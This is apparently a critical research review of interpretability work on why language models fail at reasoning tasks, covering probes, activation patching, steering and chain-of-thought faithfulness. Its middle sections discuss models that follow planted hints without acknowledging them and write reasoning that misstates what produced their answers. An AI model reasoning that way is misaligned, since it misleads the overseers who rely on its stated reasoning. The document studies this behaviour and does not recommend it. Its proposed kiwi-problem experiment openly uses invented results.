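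In the follow-up, Zoumpoulidi and colleagues translated the problems from English into French and Greek. A probe trained on all three languages did about as well as separate probes for each, or better, which makes it less likely that the probe depends on particular English phrases. But the translations preserve the missing numbers and contradictory clauses, so the probe could still be detecting those.

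The strongest evidence that models do more than detect the edit comes from experiments that don't rely on a probe's accuracy. The models that Liu's team interrupted could often decline to answer, which takes more than detecting odd wording. Xiros and colleagues also cite *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), in which Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues studied questions about a given text. Directions that separated answerable from unanswerable questions also did so on other datasets, and removing them made models worse at declining to answer. This suggests that the models used those directions, although the questions were not mathematical.

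A better test would make the same edit to two problems, leaving one solvable and the other unsolvable. In the kiwi problem, where Sunday's number is double Friday's, the researcher could delete either Friday's 44 or Saturday's 58 and then ask about either Saturday or Sunday.

| Deleted number | "How many on Saturday?" | "How many on Sunday?" |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's | 58 | Unsolvable |
| Saturday's | Unsolvable | 88 |

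Each deletion and each question appears in one solvable problem and one unsolvable problem. If the model's state held only separate traces of the deletion and the question, a linear probe could not classify all four problems correctly, for the same reason as in Merin's copy ceiling test. A probe could succeed only if the state combined the two, at least enough to reflect whether the question needs the missing number.

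Until researchers run such a test, the title "to err knowingly" goes further than the evidence. Models often have the information they need to spot the flaw and can often point it out when asked. It is less clear how often they have already noticed the flaw when they make up an answer.

### Does one direction separate reasoning from recall?

If a model answers an altered version of a familiar riddle from memory, its internal state might show that it is recalling an answer instead of working one out. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a sign in four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a direction from the average difference between the models' internal states at the last token of reasoning questions, such as GSM8K problems, and of recall questions, such as naming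 a country's capital. The two groups of questions fell on opposite sides along this direction, across subjects and in both English and Chinese.

The researchers then steered the models towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the recall side for recall questions. Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 49.0% to 53.1%, and Gemma-2-9B's score on a set of harder reasoning questions rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. Some other gains were only about one point. The researchers tuned the steering strength on separate validation questions and mainly compared the steered models with unsteered ones. This comparison doesn't show how much a random direction would have helped after the same tuning.

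The experiment most relevant to altered problems used GSM-Symbolic, where steering the models towards recall lowered scores more than it did on the original GSM8K. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could still answer some of the originals from memory. That is plausible, but if the models already found GSM-Symbolic slightly harder, any disturbance might lower their scores more there.

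Nabi tested whether such a direction stays the same when a model is trained further. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, a single direction separated 200 mathematical questions from 200 factual ones with 99.75% accuracy. Nabi then examined a publicly available version that had undergone reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The questions were still almost perfectly separable, but the cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged only 0.45 across the layers and fell as low as 0.17.

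The states in this model have 1,024 dimensions, so the cosine similarity of two random directions would typically be within about 0.03 of zero. The new direction therefore still has a lot in common with the old one, but a researcher couldn't safely reuse the old one after training. Nabi didn't train the second version, so it is also hard to be sure that reinforcement learning caused the whole change.

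Nabi ran no steering experiments, so the study doesn't contradict Hong's finding that steering can improve scores. The more serious doubt is whether the direction can show that a model is solving a particular mathematical problem from memory. Both studies defined the direction by comparing different types of question, and a mathematical question differs from a factual one in vocabulary and subject as well as in whether it requires reasoning.

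The riddle pairs would be a good test because their wording is almost identical. If the direction tracks recall, the model's states on the look-alikes it gets wrong should lie closer to the recall side than its states on those it gets right. Moving the states from the wrong answers towards the reasoning side should then correct more errors than moving them the same distance in a random direction.

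### When recognition develops during reasoning

Disguised puzzles pose the opposite difficulty, since the model has to recognize a simple structure described in unfamiliar words. In BlocksWorld, a standard planning puzzle, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks using actions such as "pick up" and "put down". A disguised version keeps the rules but renames the actions, so "pick up" might become "attack".

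*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B on puzzles disguised this way. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those with one set of new names. Across 15 sets of names, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the names suggested another coherent activity, such as gardening or a court case. When the names were random strings, it identified the puzzle as BlocksWorld and used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, while successful solutions under other names typically took 15,000 to 20,000.

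To see how the model represented the renamed actions, the researchers averaged its internal states at the action words at different points in the reasoning. At first, the state for "attack" had little in common with the states for the same action under other names. The states grew more similar until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning. By then, different words for the same action clustered together in the deeper layers.

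To test whether this change helps the model solve the puzzles, the team then averaged each action's later states across many sets of names and added the averages to the model's states early in its reasoning. Accuracy rose slightly on average, and by up to about ten percentage points for some sets of names. In the early layers, even random vectors helped, possibly because they weakened the words' ordinary meanings. From layer 20 on, the averaged states worked better than random vectors.

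In another experiment, the researchers replaced the states at the action words entirely. The model did better when each action received its own averaged state than when the researchers shuffled these states among the actions. But it still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles when every action received the same state, so it must also get information about the actions from elsewhere in the text.

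The change in internal states doesn't depend on QwQ's reasoning training. When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ's written reasoning to its base model, the base model's internal states adapted in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. The main difference between the two models may be that QwQ writes the long text that makes this adaptation possible.

At the end of the prompt, the model may still represent "attack" with its ordinary meaning, and only thousands of tokens later represent it as picking up a block. A probe applied at the end of the prompt could therefore suggest that the model missed the change, even in a run that later succeeds. If a run with this delay ends in a wrong answer, the researcher needs to know whether the new meaning formed before the model chose its first move.

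## Does the written reasoning carry the computation?

QwQ-32B's long reasoning about renamed actions seems to contribute to the computation, since the model's internal states change in a useful way as it writes. In other cases, the text may contribute much less. A model that writes "Sunday: 88" and later answers 190 may have used the 88 from its own text, or it may have computed 190 another way and written the step only because solutions normally contain one. In the second case, a mistake in the written steps would not reliably show where the computation went wrong.

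A step of written reasoning is *load-bearing* if the model uses its content to reach the answer. The reasoning is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer. Reasoning can consist of load-bearing steps and still be unfaithful, for instance if the model chose those steps to reach a number suggested in the prompt.

### Planted hints and edited steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an answer and correctly describes how they led to it. The explanation doesn't have to record every internal operation. One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model relied partly on something like a lookup table, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding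 digit by digit and carrying.

Early tests of faithfulness put a hint in the prompt and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the example questions in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and justified the choice in detail without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

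A hint test can show that the reasoning leaves out an important influence, but not whether the model used the steps it wrote. To test this, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short or corrupted it and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without a step, it probably didn't need that step.

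### Why a changed answer is ambiguous

Suppose a model solves a word problem about kiwis and answers 190. A researcher changes "Sunday: 88" to "Sunday: 98" in the written solution, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model now answers 200, it has used the edited number. But this doesn't prove that its original answer depended on the written 88. The model may have been able to reach 190 both from the text and through a separate internal calculation. The edit makes the two conflict, and the model's answer may then follow the text.

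The edit itself can also affect the model's behaviour. The model can detect that the new number doesn't fit the rest of the text, and Barez and colleagues point out that the edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would generate. Its behaviour may then become unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the step's importance.

An unchanged answer is no easier to interpret. The answer may never have depended on the step, or it may have depended on it and the model corrected the error by doubling Friday's 44 again.

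### Patching a step towards a known answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, leave the text alone and change the model's internal state at a written step. Their problems are chains of two to six lookups among invented names, so the model can't answer from memory. A two-step problem of this kind might give these facts:

- The guardian of Velmo is Grunkum.
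- The rival of Grunkum is Tasp.
- The rival of Plodet is Sirn.

When asked for the rival of Velmo's guardian, the model writes "Step 1: Grunkum", then "Step 2: Tasp", and answers Tasp. A second prompt is identical except that Velmo's guardian is Plodet, so the model writes "Step 1: Plodet". The researchers save the residual stream at the word "Plodet" and copy it, at one layer, to the position of "Grunkum" in the first run, leaving the text unchanged. If the model uses its state at that step to find the next name, it should answer Sirn, Plodet's rival.

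As in Merin's experiment with cities and capitals, a patch passes only if it changes the model's answer to this predicted one, so a patch that merely disrupts the model will rarely pass.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved and used | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
| Patched step gives the predicted answer | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Edited text gives the predicted answer | 88.2% | 67.6% |
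| Patched step, two lookups | 75–79% at every length | 68.4% |
| Patched step, six lookups | 75–79% at every length | 29.7% |

The main results for Qwen3-4B come from patches at layer 8 of 36. Copying the same states to a random position produced the predicted answer in only 11.3% of cases, and patching after the model had answered never changed anything. The patching effect was gone by layer 20, which suggests that later tokens read the step's content from earlier layers.

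The answers therefore depend on most of the written steps in these problems. The researchers also conclude that text editing overstates how much the reasoning matters. On the same items, 111 answers changed as predicted only when they edited the text and 14 only when they patched the state, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. The difference was 20.2 points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 on those with six.

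But patching may also understate how much the reasoning matters. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to it, while editing the text removes it from every layer. When two names had different numbers of tokens, the patch also covered only part of the longer one.

At least some of the gap between the two tests probably reflects what the patch misses, and one of the controls supports this. The researchers patched the fact in the prompt that the written step relies on, and treated the resulting rate of 83% as the highest that patching could achieve. That is lower than the 88.2% for edited text. The paper states that patched steps carry about 96% of the achievable effect, but their rate of 76.9% is only about 93% of 83%.

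Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest that the smaller model's patching score fell from 68.4% to 29.7% because its written steps become mere narration as the problems get longer. The fall could also come from errors in later steps, since a patch counts as a success only if the model completes all the remaining lookups on the altered path. A model that solved fewer than half of the original problems would probably fail many of these too, even if it had read the patched name correctly. At each length, the model scored 9 to 19 points higher with edited text than with patching, so its edited-text score must also have fallen by at least 28 points.

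The experiment covers two small models from one family, and the prompt contains every fact they need. In a word problem, a model can often recalculate a number instead of reading it from an earlier step, so the share of steps the model relies on could be quite different there.

### Do steps matter less towards the end?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the importance of a step by how much the model's confidence falls when they corrupt it. They change one step, for example from "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", delete all later steps and look at the logits for the answer. The margin is the right answer's logit minus that of the best wrong answer, and the score is

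100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

If corruption lowers the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it raises the margin from 4 to 6, the score is −50, which means the corrupted reasoning made the model more confident in the right answer.

The team first divides each margin by S, the average spread of the model's logits, to make scores from different models comparable. This step has no effect because the same S appears in every term of the fraction and cancels out. Dividing by the clean margin already puts the scores on a common scale.

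The researchers tested three models on GSM8K, logic puzzles about invented categories (PrOntoQA), and a task where the model must supply the next closing bracket in a sequence. The "peak step" in the table is the step, excluding the first, whose corruption had the largest average effect.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 |
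| Average score, logic puzzles | 20.6 | 84.3 | −52.5 |
| Peak step, GSM8K (of 8) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Peak step, brackets (of 12) | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Peak step, logic puzzles (of 16) | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The team calls the peak step the "reasoning horizon". They report that it lies 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and that later steps have little or even a negative effect, so one could in theory cut them. The table doesn't support such a regular pattern. The peaks range from 63% to 100% of the way through, and only three of the nine fall between 70% and 85%. In two cases the peak is the last step, which leaves nothing to cut. Later steps also have lower averages than the peak by definition, because the peak is the step with the highest average.

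Deleting the later steps also makes the scores harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the model doesn't rely on a step or that the earlier steps were already enough for the answer.

Gemma solved 99% of the logic puzzles, and the team describes its reasoning there as a rationalisation after the fact because its score was negative (−52.5). But a model that ignored its written reasoning would score close to zero, so the negative score means that the text does affect the answer, in an unexpected direction. The corrupted steps may be part of the reason. In one example, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" becomes "No wumpus is a zumpus", and a negative statement might make the answer "False" more likely, whether or not the model follows the logic.

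The team's most striking result comes from the bracket task, where a probe read the nesting depth (the number of brackets still open) from Gemma's internal states with 82% accuracy, even though the model solved 0% of the problems. The researchers conclude that Gemma represents the necessary structure but can't turn it into an answer, which would be an expression failure.

However, the text already states the depth. The written steps have the form "Seen '{', stack depth is 2", and the probe reads the model's state at the end of each step, just after that number. The probe may only be detecting a number the model has read, like the copied digits in Merin's experiments. Knowing the depth also isn't enough to solve the problem. The depth is 2 after both "[{" and "{[", but the next closing bracket is "}" in the first case and "]" in the second.

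The score of 0% is suspicious as well, because guessing among four kinds of bracket would give about 25%. A problem with Gemma's answer format or the scoring could explain it. A probe for the type of the last open bracket, applied where the text doesn't name it, would be a better test of hidden knowledge.

### Does a failed solution contain the right answer?

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for correct answers in the hidden states of written solutions that end in wrong answers. They ran each GSM8K problem twice, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. Then they copied the hidden state of a single token from the written solution to the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

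Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including 205 of the 211 that the model had got wrong with written reasoning. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

As in Han's patching experiment, each problem gave the researchers many chances to find a patch that worked. A 180-token solution allowed nearly 2,900 patches, one for each token at every second layer. In Llama's failed solutions, a median of 8.1% of patches worked. The researchers also knew the right answer, so they could tell which patches had worked. Someone without the answer would have had to choose among thousands of conflicting results.

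What the model wrote after the patch casts more doubt on the idea of a hidden solution.

| Llama's text after the patch | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Full written solution | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 10.8% |

In patched runs where Llama gave only a final answer, its accuracy was little better than the 8.7% it achieved without a patch. Most of the gain came from runs where the patch made the model write out its working, despite the instruction not to. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears. The failed solution multiplied 200 by 0.145 instead of 1.45 and ended at 229 fruits. The researchers then copied the state at the word "find" into the direct-answer run, and the model worked through the problem again, reaching 290 pears and 490 fruits. This looks more like a second attempt than the recovery of a finished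 answer.

The positions of the successful patches fit this explanation. Patches from the first quarter of a solution worked in 33.6% of cases, and those from the last quarter in 22.0%. If the states were accumulating the answer, later patches should work more often. Patches from verbs also worked much better than patches from the numbers used in calculations.

Mehrafarin and colleagues checked whether any disturbance would have the same effect. When they replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the replacements still produced the right answer. The content of the copied state therefore matters, but that content could be a tendency to start reasoning rather than a solution. Patching in a state from another problem's solution would help distinguish the two.

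In a follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the experiment to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the states whose patches had worked (c⁺) and those whose patches had failed (c⁻), and formed the direction

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They then rotated the last state of the direct-answer prompt to point along d. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning, and it wrote about 19 tokens per question instead of 197.

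The researchers built each of these directions from states that had already produced the right answer to the same question, so part of the gain was built in. When they averaged the directions for all questions in a task, Llama's accuracy stayed at 46%. Predicting the direction from the direct-answer prompt alone didn't help either. The experiment shows that some internal state leads the model to the right answer, which is a much weaker claim than that the model had found the answer and failed to state it.

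### Detecting the influence of a hint before the reasoning starts

If a model settles on a hinted answer and then justifies it, its internal state should show signs of this before it writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They asked each question without a hint and then with a hint for each option in turn. They called a response *motivated* if the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted option, and *aligned* if the model would have chosen that option anyway.

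The researchers removed responses that mentioned the hint and trained non-linear probes to tell motivated from aligned cases. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full reasoning and answer, and those applied at the end of the reasoning did better. In a harder test that also included cases where the model resisted the hint, the early probes scored 0.65 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing.

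A probe could do well early on by detecting whether the hinted option seems right to the model, even if the model has no plan to rationalise. When a model knows the subject, a hint for the right option usually produces an aligned response, and a hint for a wrong option can produce only a motivated or resistant one. The probes also had an advantage over GPT-5 nano because they learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5 nano had only a description of the task.

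Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked how well a probe could read the hinted option as the reasoning went on. In Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on one set of questions was 0.99 at the start, fell almost to the guessing rate of 0.25 in the middle and rose to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, the probe could also read the hinted option at the end of responses that didn't follow the hint. They leave to future work the question of whether the features behind their probes affect the answer.

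### When the forecast moves and the text does not

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) mainly studied a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events from news articles. They removed one article from the prompt and measured how much this changed the stated probability, the reasoning text, and the estimate of an internal probe that predicts whether the forecast will turn out to be right.

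The text changed only slightly more when the forecast changed more, with a rank correlation of 0.215 across 1,303 removed articles. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the text changed no more than it would between repeated runs on the same prompt. The probe's estimate still moved in these cases, in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

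The researchers overstate their result when they call the probe a lie detector. They measured changes in the text by overlapping words and similar character sequences, so a decisive change from "likely" to "unlikely" would barely register. Each stated probability was an average of only three runs, so some of the movements may have been noise. The probe also has an advantage because it estimates the same thing as the stated probability, the chance that a forecast is right. It may only be detecting the confidence that the model is about to state.

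The model's written reasoning showed the effect of the change much more often when the team inserted a misleading article than when they removed a real one. The model adopted and cited the false evidence on 81.2% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Readers can see an article's influence when the model discusses it, but not the effect of a missing article.

The same study offers better evidence of *performative* reasoning, in which a model keeps reasoning in writing after its answer is largely settled. The researchers made a larger, 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer before reasoning. Its immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning for 67% of the main test questions, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning rarely corrected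 it.

The two answers still differed on a third of the questions. Written reasoning also adds little to forecasting from supplied articles. On GSM8K, by contrast, writing out the steps raises Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 8.7% to 84.6%, so the answer can hardly be settled in advance for most problems. That agrees with Kudo's finding that models calculate sub-answers as they write.

A model's internal states may overlap when it answers directly and when it reasons first, but that overlap is not enough to show that the reasoning was performative. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the states from both kinds of run into thousands of features and removed the shared ones. This lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing other active features did. But they used only questions that the model answered the same way in both runs,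 and they compared the states only at the point where it gives the answer. So some of the shared features may represent the answer itself, however the model reached it.

### Is reasoning load-bearing on hard problems?

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning alone is not enough to explain a model's answer. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on it as an account of the model's internal computation, for instance by reading the steps to diagnose errors. They recommend checking such accounts with causal tests, including patching.

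They also discuss the opposing view that a model must rely on its written reasoning for hard tasks, because it can't solve them in a single pass through its layers. A large gain from written reasoning supports this view but doesn't prove it. They point out that some models do better when they can produce meaningless tokens such as dots, which add computation but no written content. The lookup experiment is more direct evidence that content can matter, since changing the model's state at one written name led to a specific different answer.

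Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's reliance on its written reasoning depends on the difficulty of the question. They took correct solutions, changed one step, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the model's accuracy on the original questions, and the second is how often it gave a wrong answer after the edit. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

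| | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama were more likely to follow an error on the tasks they found harder. The type of edit doesn't explain this, because the same edit, changing a number, led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer comes to depend on its written reasoning as a task approaches the limit of the model's ability.

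But difficulty can't be the only factor. Llama is about as accurate on GSM8K as Gemma is on BIG-Bench Hard, yet Gemma gave a wrong answer after an edit more than three times as often. The DeepSeek model, which learned to reason from a larger model, rarely followed errors even on tasks where its accuracy was low, perhaps because it checks its work more often.

Some of the wrong answers may also be unrelated to the edited step, because a model that barely solved a problem can fail after any disturbance. Scoring errors also inflate the count on BIG-Bench Hard. Two people checked a random sample of responses and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the order of the three tasks stays the same.

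The word "decorative" is misleading for the easy problems. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma still reached the right answer on GSM8K in 96% of cases after an edit, nearly always without mentioning the error. But when Ye's team corrupted a step in the same model's GSM8K solutions and made it answer at once, its margin for the right answer fell by 61.5% on average. Jia and Mu let Gemma keep writing, and the question still contained all the numbers it needed to redo the calculation. The edited step was unnecessary, but the sentences Gemma wrote after it may well have carried the computation.

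## What evidence would place a failure at recognition or in the procedure?

Editing a written step can show whether a model uses it, but not why the model wrote it. The line "88 − 5 = 83" could come from a recognition failure or a planning failure. To separate these cases, a researcher has to predict, for each kind of failure, what a probe should show and which repairs should work.

### What each kind of failure predicts

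Two repairs matter most here. A *reading repair* changes only what the model's internal state represents about the five small kiwis, from "these don't count" to "these count". A *planning repair* changes only how the model chooses operations from its reading of the story. The last column of the table describes a separate experiment, in which the researcher takes a model that normally solves the problem and switches off the components behind one step.

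| Failure | What probes should read | Patch that should repair it | Patch that should not | Errors that ablation should produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Five of Sunday's kiwis don't count | Reading repair | Planning repair | The same answer for small and rotten kiwis, with steps that fit the misreading |
| Planning | All 88 kiwis count, but a subtraction is coming | Planning repair | Reading repair, because the reading is already right | Missing, extra or swapped operations, but correct replies to questions about the story |
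| Execution | The right reading and operations, but a wrong number or result | Inserting the right number or result where the model uses it | Reading or planning repair | 44 + 58 + 116 = 218, or 44 + 58 + 88 = 180 |
| Expression | 190, as a computed value and not just copies of the inputs | Changing how the model turns its result into a reply | Reading or planning repair, or inserting numbers the model already has | A wrong reply while the probe still reads 190 |

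Ordinary activation patches replace too much to serve as these repairs. Suppose the researcher copies a finished plan, 44 + 58 + 88, from a successful run into a failed one. The answer becomes 190 whether the model misread the clause or chose the wrong operations, because the copied plan replaces the results of both steps. Replacing the clause's entire state has the same problem, as the earlier patching example showed.

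The predictions about ablation are the weakest. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages models and compares their errors with those of people who have language disorders. It treats the errors as a stress test, not as a description of what the missing component normally does. Models are not trained to work without some of their heads, so an ablated model may omit an operation for reasons that have little to do with planning.

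### A proposed test on the kiwi problem

The following design is a proposal with invented results. It assumes a model like Llama-3.3-70B, in which Qu and Gomes found that distractor clauses have most of their harmful effect between layers 22 and 36.

The researcher first needs a probe for whether the five kiwis count. A probe trained only on small and rotten kiwis could succeed by detecting the word "rotten", much as solvability probes may detect an edit to the text. Stories that combine one of two rules with one of two remarks avoid this:

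| | "Five of Sunday's kiwis were undersized" | "Five of Sunday's kiwis were unripe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Oliver counts only full-sized kiwis" | 185 | 190 |
| "Oliver counts only ripe kiwis" | 190 | 185 |

As in the test with deleted numbers, a linear probe can't classify all four stories from separate traces of the rule and the remark. Because the rule comes before the remark, the state at the remark can reflect both. The question comes last, so that state can't depend on it, although the model may predict the usual "How many does he have?".

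Next, the researcher collects many stories like the original, each with an irrelevant remark and no rule, on which the model wrongly subtracts. The probe sorts them by whether the model's state indicates that the five items count or that they don't. The researcher records this sorting before trying any repair.

Merin's clamp, which changes a state only along chosen directions, could serve as the reading repair. It would use the directions that separate "counts" from "doesn't count", and take the new value from a story in which the five items count. That story should have different objects and numbers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a similar control, copying states from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. If a state from a story about 31 pencils still changes the answer from 185 to 190, the repair can't have worked by copying in the finished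 answer.

For the planning repair, the researcher would block selected heads in layers 23 to 36 from attending to the phrase "but five of them". As a check, the model must still answer 185 for the rotten kiwis with this repair in place. The repair shouldn't help if the model misread the problem, because its state for the small kiwis would then resemble its state for the rotten ones. A repair that leaves the answer at 185 for the rotten kiwis should then do the same for the small ones.

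Blocking attention to the whole clause would be easier but less informative. *EXCISE* (2026) does this with distracting sentences in medical questions. It removes the effect of a known distractor by stopping all later positions from attending to the sentence, in every layer and head. On the kiwi problem, this should produce 190 whether the failure was at recognition or in the procedure. It should also produce 190 for the rotten kiwis, where that answer is wrong.

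If the two failures are distinct, the share of stories that each intervention corrects might look like this:

| Intervention | Probe reads "don't count" | Probe reads "count" |
|---|---|---|
| Reading repair | 70% | 8% |
| Planning repair | 11% | 64% |
| Random directions | 6% | 7% |
| Other heads from the same layers | 7% | 6% |

### Why two repairs are stronger evidence than one

If the researcher had tried only the reading repair, the gap between 70% and 8% might just reflect that the stories in the left column are easier to correct, so that any push away from subtraction would fix more of them. The random directions wouldn't rule this out, because a random direction doesn't necessarily push away from subtraction.

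The planning repair rules out the possibility that one group of stories is simply easier to correct. An easier group should do better under both repairs, but the planning repair corrects more of the stories in the right column.

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. The classic example is language after brain damage, which *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) summarises. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but understand relatively well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If only Broca's aphasia existed, grammar might just be more fragile than meaning. The paper describes the brain regions involved as only partially dissociable, so a double dissociation doesn't require two completely separate parts.

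Comparing internal states can't replace this kind of experiment. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) points out that a correlation between a model's representations and brain activity doesn't show whether processing stages are separable. Qu and Gomes hypothesize that each of their four stages can fail independently, but their similarity curves don't show this either.

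### A located error that steering could not reliably fix

Finding where a model makes an error doesn't guarantee that a researcher can correct it there. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model writes a wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B had to find the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix, a single number calculated from its 16 entries. The standard method combines smaller determinants with alternating signs. The model wrote a minus where the method requires a plus and got 323 instead of 83.

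The team collected such errors from five open-weight models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were determinants and integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign with each use. The researchers replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and used the logit lens to find the layer where that sign's lead over the correct one was largest. In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, this layer was in the last quarter of the network. Most correct signs also had their largest lead there, and the same late MLP layers wrote both correct and wrong signs.

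Those layers worked differently in different models. In Qwen, two of them pushed towards minus regardless of which sign was correct, and another pushed back most strongly when the model went on to write a plus. In Llama-3.3-70B, one of the last layers strengthened whichever sign was already ahead.

The researchers then subtracted a "minus" direction from the residual stream at these layers. At the highest strength, this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama's held-out integration problems. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases across the whole experiment. In Phi-4, the same steering flipped about 4% of the wrong minus signs on either task, although 97% of its determinant errors and all its integration errors peaked late. About 15 layers help write the sign in Phi-4, and on determinants the wrong sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits, which the steering reduced but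 rarely reversed.

Even where steering worked, it removed minus signs whether or not they were wrong. When Llama computed determinants, steering also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs, but none of 72 correct plus signs. If the researchers hadn't tested steering on correct solutions, they could have mistaken its effect for a targeted repair. Copying in an average state from correct solutions fixed almost none of the errors.

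Agarwal and his co-authors argue that an error from earlier in the network would have been visible in the middle layers, where neither sign had a clear lead. But the logit lens can miss such an error, so the model could have misrepresented the alternating signs long before the late layers produced one. For determinants, a probe could check whether the model's state represents the next term's position as odd or even. If the position is wrong, the late layers may only be producing the sign that fits it. If the position is right, the error lies in how the model converts it into a sign.

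### Heads that pass three tests and fail the fourth

The planning repair needs heads that help choose operations, but it is hard to show that a head does this. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ran four tests on attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Here are the results for adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Result |
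|---|---|
| Does switching off the heads harm this task in particular? | Yes. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. |
| Can a probe read the task from the heads' output? | Yes, with 77% to 91% accuracy across Qwen's tasks. |
| Does restoring a head's normal output undo the damage? | Yes. Restoring the leading head while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of it. |
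| Does copying the head's output into another prompt transfer the operation? | No. Copying from addition to subtraction raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch between prompts with the same operation had an effect of 1.338. |

The copied output therefore carried general information about the prompt, not the instruction to add. This is unsurprising because the leading head is in the model's first layer, where its input contains little more than the individual words.

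None of the heads passed all four tests. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and doesn't conclude that transferable states are absent elsewhere.

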